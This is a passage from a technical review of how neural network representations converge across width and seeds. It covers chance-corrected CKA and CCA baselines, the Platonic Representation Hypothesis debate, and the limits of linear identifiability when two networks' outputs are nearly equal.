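Besides the loss, the networks' outputs for individual test images and masked words also became more similar as width grew. Their similarity tables came closer to those of the widest network, as did the transformers' attention matrices, which record how much each token draws on every other token. In the last block of the ResNets, the sums entering the units were normally distributed before training but clearly not afterwards, and the new distribution was almost the same at all large widths. The ResNets had therefore learned features rather than just kept the agreement they started with. In the transformers,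 the distribution remained close to normal, but its parameters changed.

The study gives less direct evidence on whether two seeds agree. Its similarity tables show averages over several initializations, and such averages can match across widths even if the individual networks differ. Its evidence on individual seeds comes mostly from outputs. Vyas and colleagues report that the variance of the output between seeds falls in proportion to 1/N. At large widths, averaging the outputs of several networks (an ensemble) gave about the same error as a single network, which suggests that their outputs differed little. But all the networks in an ensemble saw the same batches in the same order, so some of the disagreement that ordinary independent training produces may be missing from the results. Brown and colleagues, by contrast, shuffled the data independently for each network.

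The effect of width depends strongly on the scaling. Vyas and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 that behaved identically at 128 channels, then widened them under μP and under the lazy scaling. Under μP, wider networks trained slightly faster and soon approached their limit. Under the lazy scaling, wider networks trained more slowly, and their kernels matched the task less well. Transformers with the standard scaling and one learning rate for all widths did worse still. The widest failed to learn, and among the rest, outputs did not approach those of the widest network in a regular way as width grew.

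Morcos and colleagues used a single learning rate at every width too, so the feature-learning theory doesn't strictly cover their networks. They still found the trend, which might mean the mechanism is robust to the scaling or something else contributed.

### Where narrow networks deviate

On the harder tasks, networks of different widths had the same loss at first, but the narrower a network was, the sooner it fell behind. This happens because small errors in the tables compound. Suppose the remaining error on some part of the task shrinks as e^(−λt) in the infinite network, and a narrow network learns that part 1 percent more slowly. The narrow network's error is 1 percent larger than the infinite network's when the infinite network's error has fallen to 37 percent of its initial value, and 5 percent larger when it has fallen to 0.7 percent.

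Vyas and colleagues split the shortfall of narrow networks into variance, which an ensemble removes, and bias, which is the gap that remains between the ensemble and the infinitely wide network. For narrow networks the bias was much larger, and a single wide network outperformed an ensemble of narrower ones. This agrees with Kornblith and colleagues' finding that networks resemble others of their own width more than they resemble the widest network.

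To find where the bias comes from, Vyas and colleagues trained small networks in the lazy regime to fit a quadratic polynomial. A kernel method learns some patterns quickly and others slowly, at rates given by the kernel's eigenvalues. These rates hardly depended on width, but in narrow networks, more of the target consisted of patterns the kernel learns slowly. The kernels of the trained ResNets changed with width in the same way, though only slightly.

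The size of the deviations doesn't fully match the theory. Late in training, the loss on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 followed a curve of the form C/N^β + D very closely, where N is the width, which suggests that a limit exists. The standard correction to the infinite-width theory predicts β = 1 for every task, but the fitted values differed between tasks and were well away from 1. The 1/N reasoning therefore appears to work well early in training but only roughly later.

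Training on repeated data causes larger deviations. When Vyas and colleagues trained on 200,000 images for many epochs, differences in training loss between widths, and between single networks and ensembles, persisted even at the largest widths, although the same differences on test images still shrank toward zero. When they trained on 50,000 images with half the labels noisy, networks of different widths also differed considerably on test images, and the variance between seeds was much larger. Some ensembles of narrower networks outperformed ensembles of wider ones.

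Most of the experiments on representations in the earlier sections used many passes over CIFAR-10, so they belong to this less orderly setting. Networks of different widths can still agree somewhat there. In one of Vyas and colleagues' experiments, ResNets of different widths had similar average final-layer kernels after 20 epochs on CIFAR-10, at about 95 percent accuracy. But Nguyen and colleagues trained for far longer, and the dominant images in their widest networks differed from seed to seed. In the infinite-width limit, every seed would give the same similarity table, so those networks were evidently not close to it. The theory holds training length fixed as width grows, and Vyas and colleagues make no claim about limits in which both increase together.

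### Disagreement that comes from the data

Even in the limit, the settled tables depend on the training data, so two infinitely wide networks trained on different samples of the same task can still disagree. Greater width can't remove the disagreement that comes from the data.

Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, studied this other source of disagreement. They considered two networks that learn the same linear rule from separate datasets, each with n examples, d input dimensions and random noise in the answers. The networks have one hidden layer and no nonlinear function. The signal-to-noise ratio S is the variance of the rule's weights divided by the variance of the noise. With α now standing for n/d, the correlation between what the two hidden layers represent is

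ρ = S / (S + 1/(α − 1)) if α > 1,

ρ = αS / (S + 1/(1 − α)) if α < 1.

At S = 5, the formula gives 0.42 for α = 0.7, zero for α = 1, 0.33 for α = 1.1 and 0.83 for α = 2. Agreement falls to zero at α = 1, where the network has just enough freedom to fit every noisy answer exactly, because the noise affects the weights most there. It rises again with more data. The derivation assumes that the two datasets have the same principal directions, but simulations with 200 input dimensions and 100 hidden units matched the formula.

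The width of the hidden layer doesn't appear in the formula. When training starts from small weights, every hidden unit of such a network ends up computing a multiple of the same weighted sum of the inputs, so adding units brings no new random features to average over. This is specific to the linear model and doesn't show that width is irrelevant in general.

Umar and Laio found a similar dip in networks with 20 ReLU units and in convolutional classifiers trained on separate halves of CIFAR-10 or smaller subsets. For these networks, they measured agreement by how well an input's nearest neighbour in one network predicts closeness in the other, and plotted it against the number of examples per network parameter. They changed only the number of examples and left the effect of hidden-layer width to future work. Although widening a network also changes this ratio by adding parameters, their results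 don't show that agreement would fall and then rise with width. The two convolutional networks in each pair also started from the same initial weights, whereas networks compared across seeds usually start from different weights and train on the same data.

Their results bear on whether wide networks agree more only because they are more accurate. In the linear model with fewer examples than dimensions, a higher signal-to-noise ratio made networks agree more but increased their test error, so agreement can rise without accuracy improving. This is weak evidence about the width experiments, however, because changing the signal-to-noise ratio changes the task. With scarce data, a stronger signal probably raises the error because there is more signal that the network fails to learn.

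## How much agreement chance alone produces in wide layers

A wide layer has many directions, and with a limited number of inputs, some of them will resemble directions in any other wide layer by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that this raises many similarity scores as layers get wider, even when the two representations are unrelated. A score that rises with width is therefore evidence of convergence only if it rises faster than the score two unrelated representations would get.

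### Unrelated layers with many units

For two unrelated layers of d units, compared on n inputs, the expected mean squared canonical correlation is d/(n − 1). After centering, one unit's activations on the n inputs are a point in a space of n − 1 dimensions, and d linearly independent units span a d-dimensional subspace of it. A direction unrelated to this subspace has, on average, a share d/(n − 1) of its squared length inside it. Kornblith and colleagues showed that the mean squared canonical correlation is such a share, namely the fraction of variance that one layer's units explain in the other layer, once the other layer's directions have been made uncorrelated and given equal variance.

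For linear CKA, suppose that all units have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with one another, both within each layer and between the two layers.

- Each of the d² entries of YᵀX is a sum of n products of unrelated numbers, with an expected square of about n. The numerator ‖YᵀX‖² is about d²n.
- XᵀX has d diagonal entries of about n and roughly d² other entries with an expected square of about n. Its squared size is about dn² + d²n, or dn(n + d), and the same goes for YᵀY.

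Dividing d²n by dn(n + d) gives

CKA ≈ d/(n + d).

| Units d | Mean squared canonical correlation, n = 10,000 | Linear CKA, n = 10,000 | Mean squared canonical correlation, n = 1,024 | Linear CKA, n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 512 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3,584 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 1 | 0.78 |

The best matches between unrelated layers can look more convincing than the averages suggest. With 10,000 inputs, random-matrix theory predicts that the largest canonical correlation between two such layers is about 0.96 when each has 3,584 units and about 0.22 when each has 128.

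Gröger and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations with up to 2,048 units and 4,096 inputs. CKA rose steadily with d/n, and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) approached its maximum once there were as many units as inputs, as Kornblith and colleagues' theorem implies. SVCCA hardly changed with width because it first reduces each layer to a few directions. Noise with occasional extreme values gave similar results to normally distributed noise.

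CKA behaves like this because it compares two tables of similarities between inputs. As unrelated units are added, the similarity of any two different inputs averages out to zero relative to an input's similarity to itself. Both tables therefore approach the identity matrix, in which every input is equally unlike every other, so CKA approaches 1. This is a special case of the formula N/(N + D + 1) from the previous section, with D, the effective number of dimensions, at its maximum of n − 1.

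Width also inflates CKA when two layers are related. Gröger and colleagues considered layers in which each pair of corresponding units has a correlation of ρ and the units are otherwise unrelated. With unlimited inputs, CKA would be ρ². With n inputs and d units per layer, the reasoning above gives about (ρ²n + d)/(n + d), which approaches 1 as d grows, whatever ρ is. For example, if ρ = 0.5, CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs, but it is about 0.63 with 1,024 units and 1,024 inputs.

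### Why real layers have lower baselines

The figures for CKA assume that a layer spreads its variance evenly over all its units, which trained layers do not do. *From Plato to Aristotle* gives the exact baseline for any pair of layers. If someone randomly reassigns the inputs of one network, the expected CKA is

√(D_A D_B) / (n − 1),

where D_A and D_B are the participation ratios of the two layers on those inputs. For uncorrelated units of equal variance, this reduces to the d/(n + d) above. But a layer of 3,584 filters with most of its variance in a few directions might have a D of only 20. Its baseline at 10,000 inputs would be 0.002 instead of 0.26.

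For CKA, width raises the baseline only if wider layers also use more dimensions. Canonical correlations, however, give weak directions the same weight as strong ones, so 3,584 linearly independent filters have a baseline of 0.36 even if 3,000 of them carry almost no variance.

The effective dimension seems to grow with width in some real networks. Gröger and colleagues studied two families of vision transformers, DINOv2 and AugReg. Models within each family share a training objective and data but differ in width. On a fixed set of 1,024 images, the chance level of CKA between two models rose with their combined width (correlation 0.88).

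### Shuffling the inputs

Gröger and colleagues estimate the baseline directly from the two networks, so they need no assumptions about how the variance is distributed. Their procedure works for any similarity score with a known maximum, here taken to be 1:

1. Compute the score s for the two networks on the same inputs.
2. Shuffle the rows of one activation matrix, so that the activations for a dog in one network might line up with those for a truck in the other. Recompute the score, and repeat this K times.
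3. Sort all K + 1 scores, including the original, and take as threshold τ the value about 95 percent of the way up. With K = 200, this is the 191st of 201.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

Shuffling destroys the correspondence between the networks but leaves each network's representation intact, including its width and effective dimension. A perfect score stays at 1, and two unrelated networks score above zero at most 5 percent of the time.

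In the example with a true CKA of 0.25, the raw score was about 0.63 and shuffled scores would be about 0.5. The calibrated score is (0.625 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.25, which is the true value. (The threshold lies slightly above the average shuffled score, a difference this calculation ignores.)

Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles, which took them only 20 milliseconds per pair of layers for linear CKA on an old graphics card. The method's guarantee requires the inputs to be interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as several frames of one video, the shuffling has to account for the groups.

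Researchers designed earlier corrections for particular scores, including CKA and representational similarity analysis. In CKA, each similarity table has large positive entries on its diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and these raise the agreement between any two tables. Debiased CKA leaves out the diagonal and adjusts for the centering. Its average over shuffles is exactly zero at any width, and with 1,024 inputs a single shuffle's score typically differs from zero by about 0.0014. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* argues for this version in comparisons between networks and brains, where recordings often have many more measured features than stimuli. It notes that publications continued to use the biased version after 2019.

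In simulations, the calibrated scores of Gröger and colleagues closely matched debiased CKA. They also tested a correction that Chun and colleagues proposed in 2025 for dependence between units. The corrected score stayed near its maximum at every width when the layers shared a signal, and varied widely around zero when they did not. Gröger and colleagues point out that the simulated units were independent by design, so this is not a fair test of that method.

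No correction of this kind removes the agreement between untrained networks described in the previous section. For two untrained networks with 1,000 units per layer, a D of 100 and 10,000 inputs, the expected CKA is 0.91. After shuffling it would be only about 0.01, so the calibrated score would still be about 0.9. Shuffling tests only whether two representations are related at all, so researchers still need the untrained baseline to tell how much of the relation comes from training.

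Untrained image networks should score above the shuffled baseline because some photographs are much more alike than others, and the networks can preserve those similarities. Calibrated CKA did stay at zero in one of Gröger and colleagues' simulations, which passed the same random inputs through two unrelated random networks, but those inputs were normally distributed noise. If such inputs have many dimensions, they are all about equally dissimilar, which leaves the networks little structure to preserve.

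### The best of many layer pairs

Researchers who compare different architectures often don't know which layers correspond, so they compute the score for every pair of layers and report the highest. This creates a second kind of inflation, because two networks with L_A and L_B layers have M = L_A × L_B pairs, and the highest of M chance scores is larger than a typical one.

If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the highest would on average exceed the mean by about 1.0σ for 4 pairs, 2.6σ for 144 pairs and 4.0σ for 16,384 pairs. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the effective number of comparisons is smaller. Gröger and colleagues proved an upper bound on this excess that does not assume independence and grows with √(log M), where M is the number of pairs. Deeper models can therefore appear to agree more just because they have more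 layers to choose from. They also tend to be wider, so inflation from depth and inflation from width usually occur together.

In a simulation with unrelated networks of 2 to 128 layers, correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest corrected score still gave scores that rose with depth. Gröger and colleagues instead apply the same shuffle to all layers of one network, find the highest score among all pairs, and repeat. They set the threshold from the distribution of these highest scores, and this correction eliminated the rise with depth.

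### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Gröger and colleagues developed the method to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks are trained on images and others on text. Part of the evidence was that larger language models had higher similarity scores with vision models.

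The 2026 study repeated the comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. Some layers had eight times as many units as there were inputs. For each of the 204 pairs of models, the researchers took the highest score over all pairs of layers. Besides CKA, they measured nearest-neighbour overlap, which is the share of an image's 10 most similar images in the vision model whose captions are also among the 10 most similar to its own caption in the language model. The overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n inputs, or about 0.01 here, whatever the width of the layers.

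The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability. The Procrustes figures, which measure fit after the best rotation, come from fewer models because they take a lot of computation.

| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a radial basis function kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
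| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Overlap of 100 nearest neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that convergence largely disappears in global measures but remains in nearest neighbours. The models still have some global similarity, since all 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both kinds of measure. Only the growth of that similarity with capability is in doubt, and for linear CKA a correlation of 0.45 remains.

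Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that responds only to the distances between very close inputs. After calibration, it showed no agreement beyond chance for most pairs. The models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but apparently not on how close those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues named this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

### Replies to the revision

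*From Plato to Aristotle* argues that the correction may have removed the global trend. The baseline for neighbour overlap is the same in every layer, but for CKA it is highest in the layers with the most effective dimensions. When researchers calibrate a maximum over layers, those layers set the threshold, even if the highest actual score comes from other layers.

Suppose a small model's best score is 0.30 and its highest baseline is 0.10, while a large model's best score is 0.35 and its highest baseline is 0.25. The raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.22 to 0.13. If the large model's best score came from a layer with a baseline of only 0.10, calibrating against that layer's baseline would have given 0.28, which is higher than the small model's 0.22.

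The paper tested this on four families of language models, computing the rank correlation between model size and CKA within each family.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend disappeared, weakened or reversed in the three families where the highest baseline grew at least as fast as the raw score. It survived in Pythia, where that baseline grew more slowly than the score. When the researchers instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the models, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. They consider global convergence an open question.

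I find the evidence for this explanation suggestive but incomplete.

LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contribute only three model sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. On LLaMA-1, calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the trend, to −0.88. The researchers had predicted that the trend would keep its direction, and the example above suggests the same.

The two papers also disagree about debiased CKA, whose baseline is zero in every layer. Calibration should therefore hardly affect its trend, and in *From Plato to Aristotle* it changed the trend by at most 0.06 in any family. Gröger and colleagues saw the trend fall from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration. They computed the correlation across all models instead of within families, which may explain the difference.

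Preprocessing matters at least as much. When Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations before scaling each input's vector to length 1, agreement at the middle layers of BLOOMZ rose with model size, with correlations of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. Without the clipping, agreement fell with model size, and the correlations were −1.00 and −0.92. So even the neighbour-overlap trend, which survives calibration, depends on the choice of preprocessing.

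*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects to the contrast between local and global agreement because neighbour overlap and CKA differ in both scale and the information they use, and either could explain a difference in their results. Neighbour overlap uses only the identity of the neighbours, while CKA uses the sizes of the similarities.

Another reply, *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), questions the neighbour evidence. The overlap between vision and language models dropped when the number of items grew from 1,024 to millions while the number of neighbours stayed small and fixed. The overlap remained stable when the nearest 1 percent of items were counted instead. The paper interprets the remaining agreement as coarse.

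In *From Plato to Aristotle*, the median overlap between the 10 nearest items in vision models and in language models fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. Part of this drop is expected, because the 10 nearest items in a larger collection are closer together and harder to tell apart. Chance agreement also fell, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the overlap went from about 2 times chance to about 14 times chance.

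### Chance in the width experiments

Chance agreement alone cannot explain the 2018 result, because Morcos and colleagues compared 128 filters from every network, so the chance baseline was the same at width factor 0.25 as at factor 7. If they had used the whole final layer with 10,000 images, the expected mean squared correlation between unrelated layers would have risen from 0.013 at factor 0.25 to 0.36 at factor 7, and much of the trend might have been spurious.

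The measured distances are also well below the chance level, even for untrained networks. With 10,000 images, two unrelated sets of 128 filters would have a PWCCA distance of about 0.90. Trained networks had distances of 0.47 to 0.28, and untrained networks had distances of 0.67 to 0.63.

The 2019 result is harder to assess because Kornblith and colleagues varied the number of units. They used the CIFAR-10 test set, so n is 10,000, but they don't state d for this experiment, and it depends on how they built the activation matrix. If they averaged each channel over the image, d is the number of channels, but if they counted every position separately, a layer with 64 channels has up to 65,536 units. With that many units, the baseline for uncorrelated units of equal variance would be 0.87, uncomfortably close to the values near 1 that they reported for wide networks.

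Real activations, however, are substantially correlated, especially at neighbouring image positions. For chance to produce a CKA of 0.9 with 10,000 images, both layers would need a participation ratio of about 9,000, with almost every image unlike every other. If both ratios were 100, chance would produce a CKA of 0.01. Layers whose useful content fits into a few dozen directions probably have ratios much closer to 100.

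Two other findings by Kornblith and colleagues also count against chance as the explanation. They found much lower CKA between trained and untrained networks than between trained ones, although chance agreement would raise both. They also found that networks generally resembled others of their own width more than they resembled the widest network. If effective dimension grows with width, chance alone would produce the opposite pattern, because the baseline √(D_A D_B)/(n − 1) rises when the widest network replaces a narrower one in the comparison.

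Chance inflation is therefore unlikely to account for much of the 2019 trend. Recomputing the curve with debiased CKA, or shuffling the images at each width, would show how much it contributes. The layer-search effect doesn't arise in either experiment, because both compared corresponding layers.

The result for the global trend in the Platonic comparison is weak evidence about networks that differ only in their seed. Gröger and colleagues compared pretrained models that differed in architecture, training data and often the kind of input, and in the language models width grew together with depth and capability. Similarity between such models is low, so the chance baseline makes up a large part of the score. With a threshold of 0.05, correcting for chance lowers a raw CKA of 0.20 to 0.16, but a raw CKA of 0.95 between two seeds stays at 0.95 after rounding.

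*From Plato to Aristotle* directly compares four pairs of Pythia-410M language models trained from different seeds. As the number of inputs grew from 256 to 16,384, the overlap between the paired models' 10 nearest neighbours stayed almost constant, while the overlap between vision and language models fell by about a third with each doubling. Models that differ only in seed apparently agree even on how to distinguish very similar inputs. The Pythia models all had the same width, so the comparison can't show whether wider ones would agree more.

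## Networks with nearly the same outputs and different embeddings

Networks that differ only in their seed often have similar outputs, but nearly equal outputs do not require similar representations. A theorem supports inferring similar representations in the last hidden layer when the outputs are exactly equal. Similar outputs therefore do not by themselves explain the agreement between seeds, or any increase in that agreement with width.

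### Exactly equal outputs

Most classifiers and language models produce their output in the same way. The network turns an input x into a vector f(x) of M numbers, the activations of its last hidden layer, known as the embedding. It also has a vector g(y) of the same length for every possible label y. In a language model, x is the text so far and the labels are the tokens that could come next. The probability of a label is

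p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all labels y′. A label is likely if its vector points in roughly the same direction as the embedding. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* shows that this family includes GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT as well as ordinary classifiers.

The probabilities can't determine the embedding completely, because a change to the label vectors can undo any invertible linear map of it, just as the next layer's weights can for any hidden layer. The theorem, called linear identifiability, states that under one condition this is the only freedom. To prove it, choose a reference label y₀. The sum in the denominator cancels when one probability is divided by another, so

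log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

A second network with the same probabilities, but with embedding f′ and label vectors g′, must have the same value on the right-hand side. For M labels y, let L be the matrix whose columns are the differences g(y) − g(y₀), and let L′ be the corresponding matrix for the second network. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x) for every input x. If L is invertible, f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x), and the matrix (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ is the same for all inputs.

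The condition, called diversity, is that the embeddings and the differences between label vectors each span all M dimensions. This requires at least M + 1 labels. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, so it needs at least 769 labels, and it has about 50,000 tokens. CIFAR-10 has ten labels, enough for only nine dimensions. If two CIFAR-10 classifiers with wider last layers had equal outputs, the same argument would show that they share the nine or fewer directions their outputs depend on, but the other directions could differ. Kornblith and colleagues found about ten shared directions in a last hidden layer of 64 units, which is close to what equal outputs alone would produce.

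The theorem is a good reason to use CCA for this layer. CCA ignores invertible linear maps, so under the diversity condition two networks with identical outputs always have a mean canonical correlation of 1. Their CKA can be lower, as in the two-unit example with one unit enlarged tenfold. CCA is slightly too permissive, though, because it compares only the embeddings and not the label vectors, so two networks can score 1 and still have different outputs.

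### Nearly equal outputs

Independently trained networks never have exactly the same outputs, so the theorem is useful in practice only if it also holds approximately. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* tests this with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

KL = Σ p(y | x) log( p(y | x) / p′(y | x) ), summed over labels and averaged over inputs.

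The KL divergence between two networks' outputs is zero only if the networks give the same probabilities. The usual training loss also equals a KL divergence, between the data's labels and the network's output, plus a constant.

The paper proves that the KL divergence between two networks can be arbitrarily small without any linear map relating their embeddings. The construction starts with label vectors of equal length ρ that point in different directions, and places each input's embedding closest to the vector of its label. The second network assigns the same vectors to different labels, and each embedding moves with its label. The construction then increases ρ in both networks while keeping the embeddings fixed.

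An example with just four labels in two dimensions shows how this works. Suppose every input's embedding has length 1 and points exactly at its label's vector, and network B swaps the positions of labels 3 and 4.

| Label | Embedding in network A | Embedding in network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |

A linear map from A to B would have to leave the first two points where they are. Only the identity does that, and it also leaves the other two points in place. If the labels are equally common, the canonical correlations are 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5.

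Both networks give the correct label a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−ρ))², which is 0.91 at ρ = 3 and 0.9998 at ρ = 9. They differ only in the probabilities they give the wrong labels. For an input with label 2, network A makes label 3 more likely than label 4 by a factor of e^ρ, and network B does the reverse. This difference grows with ρ, but the KL divergence weights it by the probability of the wrong labels, which shrinks faster. The KL divergence therefore falls from 0.13 at ρ = 3 to 0.0011 at ρ = 9, while the mean canonical correlation remains at 0.5.

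The researchers also simulated a more thorough rearrangement. As the label vectors grew from length 3 to length 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001. They proved that two such networks can both have a training loss as close to zero as one likes, provided each input has only one correct label. Low loss therefore doesn't guarantee similar embeddings.

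Real networks are continuous functions, which limits the construction somewhat. If embeddings lie right up to the boundary between two labels and no two inputs share an embedding, one of the two networks must be discontinuous. This problem doesn't arise when inputs can share an embedding, as they do in the table.

### Ten classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings

The proof shows that such pairs exist, but training might never produce them. To test this, the researchers trained ten ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, with the embedding reduced to two dimensions so they could plot it. The images of each class formed a cluster, and the order of the clusters varied between seeds. Automobiles were next to trucks and cats next to dogs in all ten networks. Airplanes were next to birds in five networks, but frogs lay between them in four others.

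In one pair of networks, the truck cluster was between automobiles and ships in the first and between automobiles and horses in the second. The networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, and their mean canonical correlation was 0.55. The researchers suggest that some classes look so similar that separating them would hurt performance, while others can go in several equally good places.

Clusters swap positions between these two networks, as in the proof, but the networks' outputs are not nearly equal. The KL divergence between their outputs was about 1.13, almost as large as their test losses, so the networks reached similar losses with quite different predictions.

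The result also depends heavily on the embedding having only two dimensions. The most likely label depends only on the embedding's direction, so the ten classes are arranged around a circle and each has two neighbours. With nine or more dimensions, the centres of ten clusters generally span nine dimensions, and a linear map plus a shift can turn any such arrangement into any other. CCA ignores both, so a different arrangement of the centres could not lower the score. Two ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers could still differ in how they arrange the images within each class, but this experiment provides little evidence about that.

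The problem is more likely in language models, because they have far more labels than dimensions. Usually only a few tokens are plausible next, and the KL divergence hardly depends on how a model ranks the rest. But a token that is implausible in one context is plausible in another, which constrains its vector relative to those of similar tokens. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* compared the four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last hidden layers were much more correlated across models than three earlier layers were. This suggests that training doesn't give these models unrelated last layers, even though they differ in width, depth and initial weights.

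### Distances that count unlikely labels

The KL divergence misses the rearrangement because it gives unlikely labels almost no weight. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* proposes a distance that treats likely and unlikely labels alike. For each label, it rescales each network's log-probabilities by how much they vary across inputs relative to a reference label. It then measures how much the difference between the two networks' rescaled values varies across inputs, and takes the largest result over the labels. The full distance also includes the same calculation with inputs and labels exchanged, plus minor terms that make it a proper metric. In the simulation, this distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell almost to zero.

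If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the embeddings is at most 2Mε. Dissimilarity is scored from 0 to 1 after multiplying each embedding by Lᵀ to take the label vectors into account. The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions but 0.00065 for 768. Widening the last layer therefore makes the guarantee harder to obtain. The two CIFAR-10 networks had a distance of about 1.55, which is far too large for the bound to be informative.

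A simpler distance appears in a follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. The logits are the dot products f(x)·g(y), shifted so that they average zero over the labels. The squared logit distance d² is the squared difference between two networks' logits, summed over labels and averaged over inputs. Nielsen and colleagues proved that

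mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(Mμ),

where μ is the variance of one network's logits along the weakest of their M directions. The weakest direction matters because CCA counts all directions equally. A network with one very weak direction gets almost no guarantee, even if its logits closely match the other network's.

Nielsen and colleagues also worked out when a small KL divergence guarantees a small d. If both networks give every label a probability of at least τ on every input, d² is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. When τ is 0.001, that factor is about 190,000. When the labels are 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 0.00002 and the factor is at least 23 million, so the bound is of little practical use.

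In their distillation experiments, student networks learned to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Students trained to minimize a logit distance ended up with embeddings more linearly similar to the teacher's than students trained to minimize the KL divergence. On one image dataset, linear classifiers could read human-interpretable concepts from the teacher's embedding but did very poorly on the embedding of the student trained with the KL divergence. These experiments show that ordinary training can match outputs well without matching embeddings, but they don't compare independently trained networks, because a student copies its teacher.

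### Width on a synthetic task

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* also includes a width experiment. The inputs are 20,000 points in a plane, drawn from a normal distribution, and a point's label depends on its angle. Each class consists of two opposite slices of the circle. The researchers made versions of the task with 4, 6, 10 and 18 classes. They trained networks whose three fully connected layers were 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 units wide, using 20 seeds at each width, and kept only those with an accuracy above 90 percent. The table shows how many they kept. They left out any setting where fewer than five networks remained.

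| Classes | Width 16 | Width 32 | Width 64 | Width 128 | Width 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 19 | 20 |
| 10 | left out | 9 | 16 | 19 | 19 |
| 18 | left out | left out | 10 | 12 | 19 |

As width grew, the distance between two networks' output distributions fell on average and varied less from pair to pair. The dissimilarity of their embeddings fell along with this distance, even where the distance was too large for the bound to limit the dissimilarity.

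In this experiment, only the layers before the embedding get wider. The embedding has two dimensions at every width, so the trend cannot come from chance agreement or the sampling of units, which were problems in the earlier experiments. Differences in accuracy may still contribute to the trend. All the networks compared exceeded 90 percent accuracy, but wide networks reached that level more often and may have exceeded it by more.

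The task may also make agreement unusually easy. Neighbouring classes share a boundary, and a network has to give the two classes similar probabilities for points close to it. This pushes the classes together in the embedding, which largely fixes their order around the circle. Photographs of trucks and ships don't share such a boundary, which may be why the CIFAR-10 networks could arrange their clusters in different orders.

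The earlier experiments in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* are consistent with this. In a simulation with 18 classes arranged by angle, another network of the same architecture produced the labels, so a perfect fit was possible. The mean canonical correlation between two seeds reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps.

The same researchers also trained networks on CIFAR-10 to pick out the bottom patch of an image, given a patch from the top. These are the models whose similarity rose with the number of hidden units. Their embedding always had 64 dimensions, so here too the trend can't come from comparing larger representations. Similarity also rose over the course of training and with the size of the dataset. The researchers take these trends as support for the theorem, since more capacity, data and training should all bring a network closer to the theorem's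 ideal solution. But Theorem 3.1 of the 2025 work, the result on small KL divergences, means that approaching the lowest possible loss isn't enough to make representations similar. Something else about training or wide networks must make networks reach similar solutions among the many with low loss.

### Earlier layers

Linear identifiability covers only the last hidden layer, because the layers before it affect the output through nonlinear functions. Two networks can compute the same outputs with quite different earlier layers. Conclusions about those layers require a further assumption about how the rest of the network uses them.

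In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) assume that the later layers roughly preserve distances. They first distinguish two properties that earlier work often treated as one. A representation is statistically identifiable if every training run arrives at the same one, up to some simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches the hidden factors that generated the data, such as the position and colour of an object. If every training run learned the same representation but it mixed position with colour, it would be statistically but not structurally identifiable.

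Their definition allows for an error ε, the largest distance between the two representations of any input after the best transformation. Suppose that the network's outputs are identifiable, and that the layers after the one in question stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Then that layer is identifiable up to rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of

ε = c√(2L + L²)Δ,

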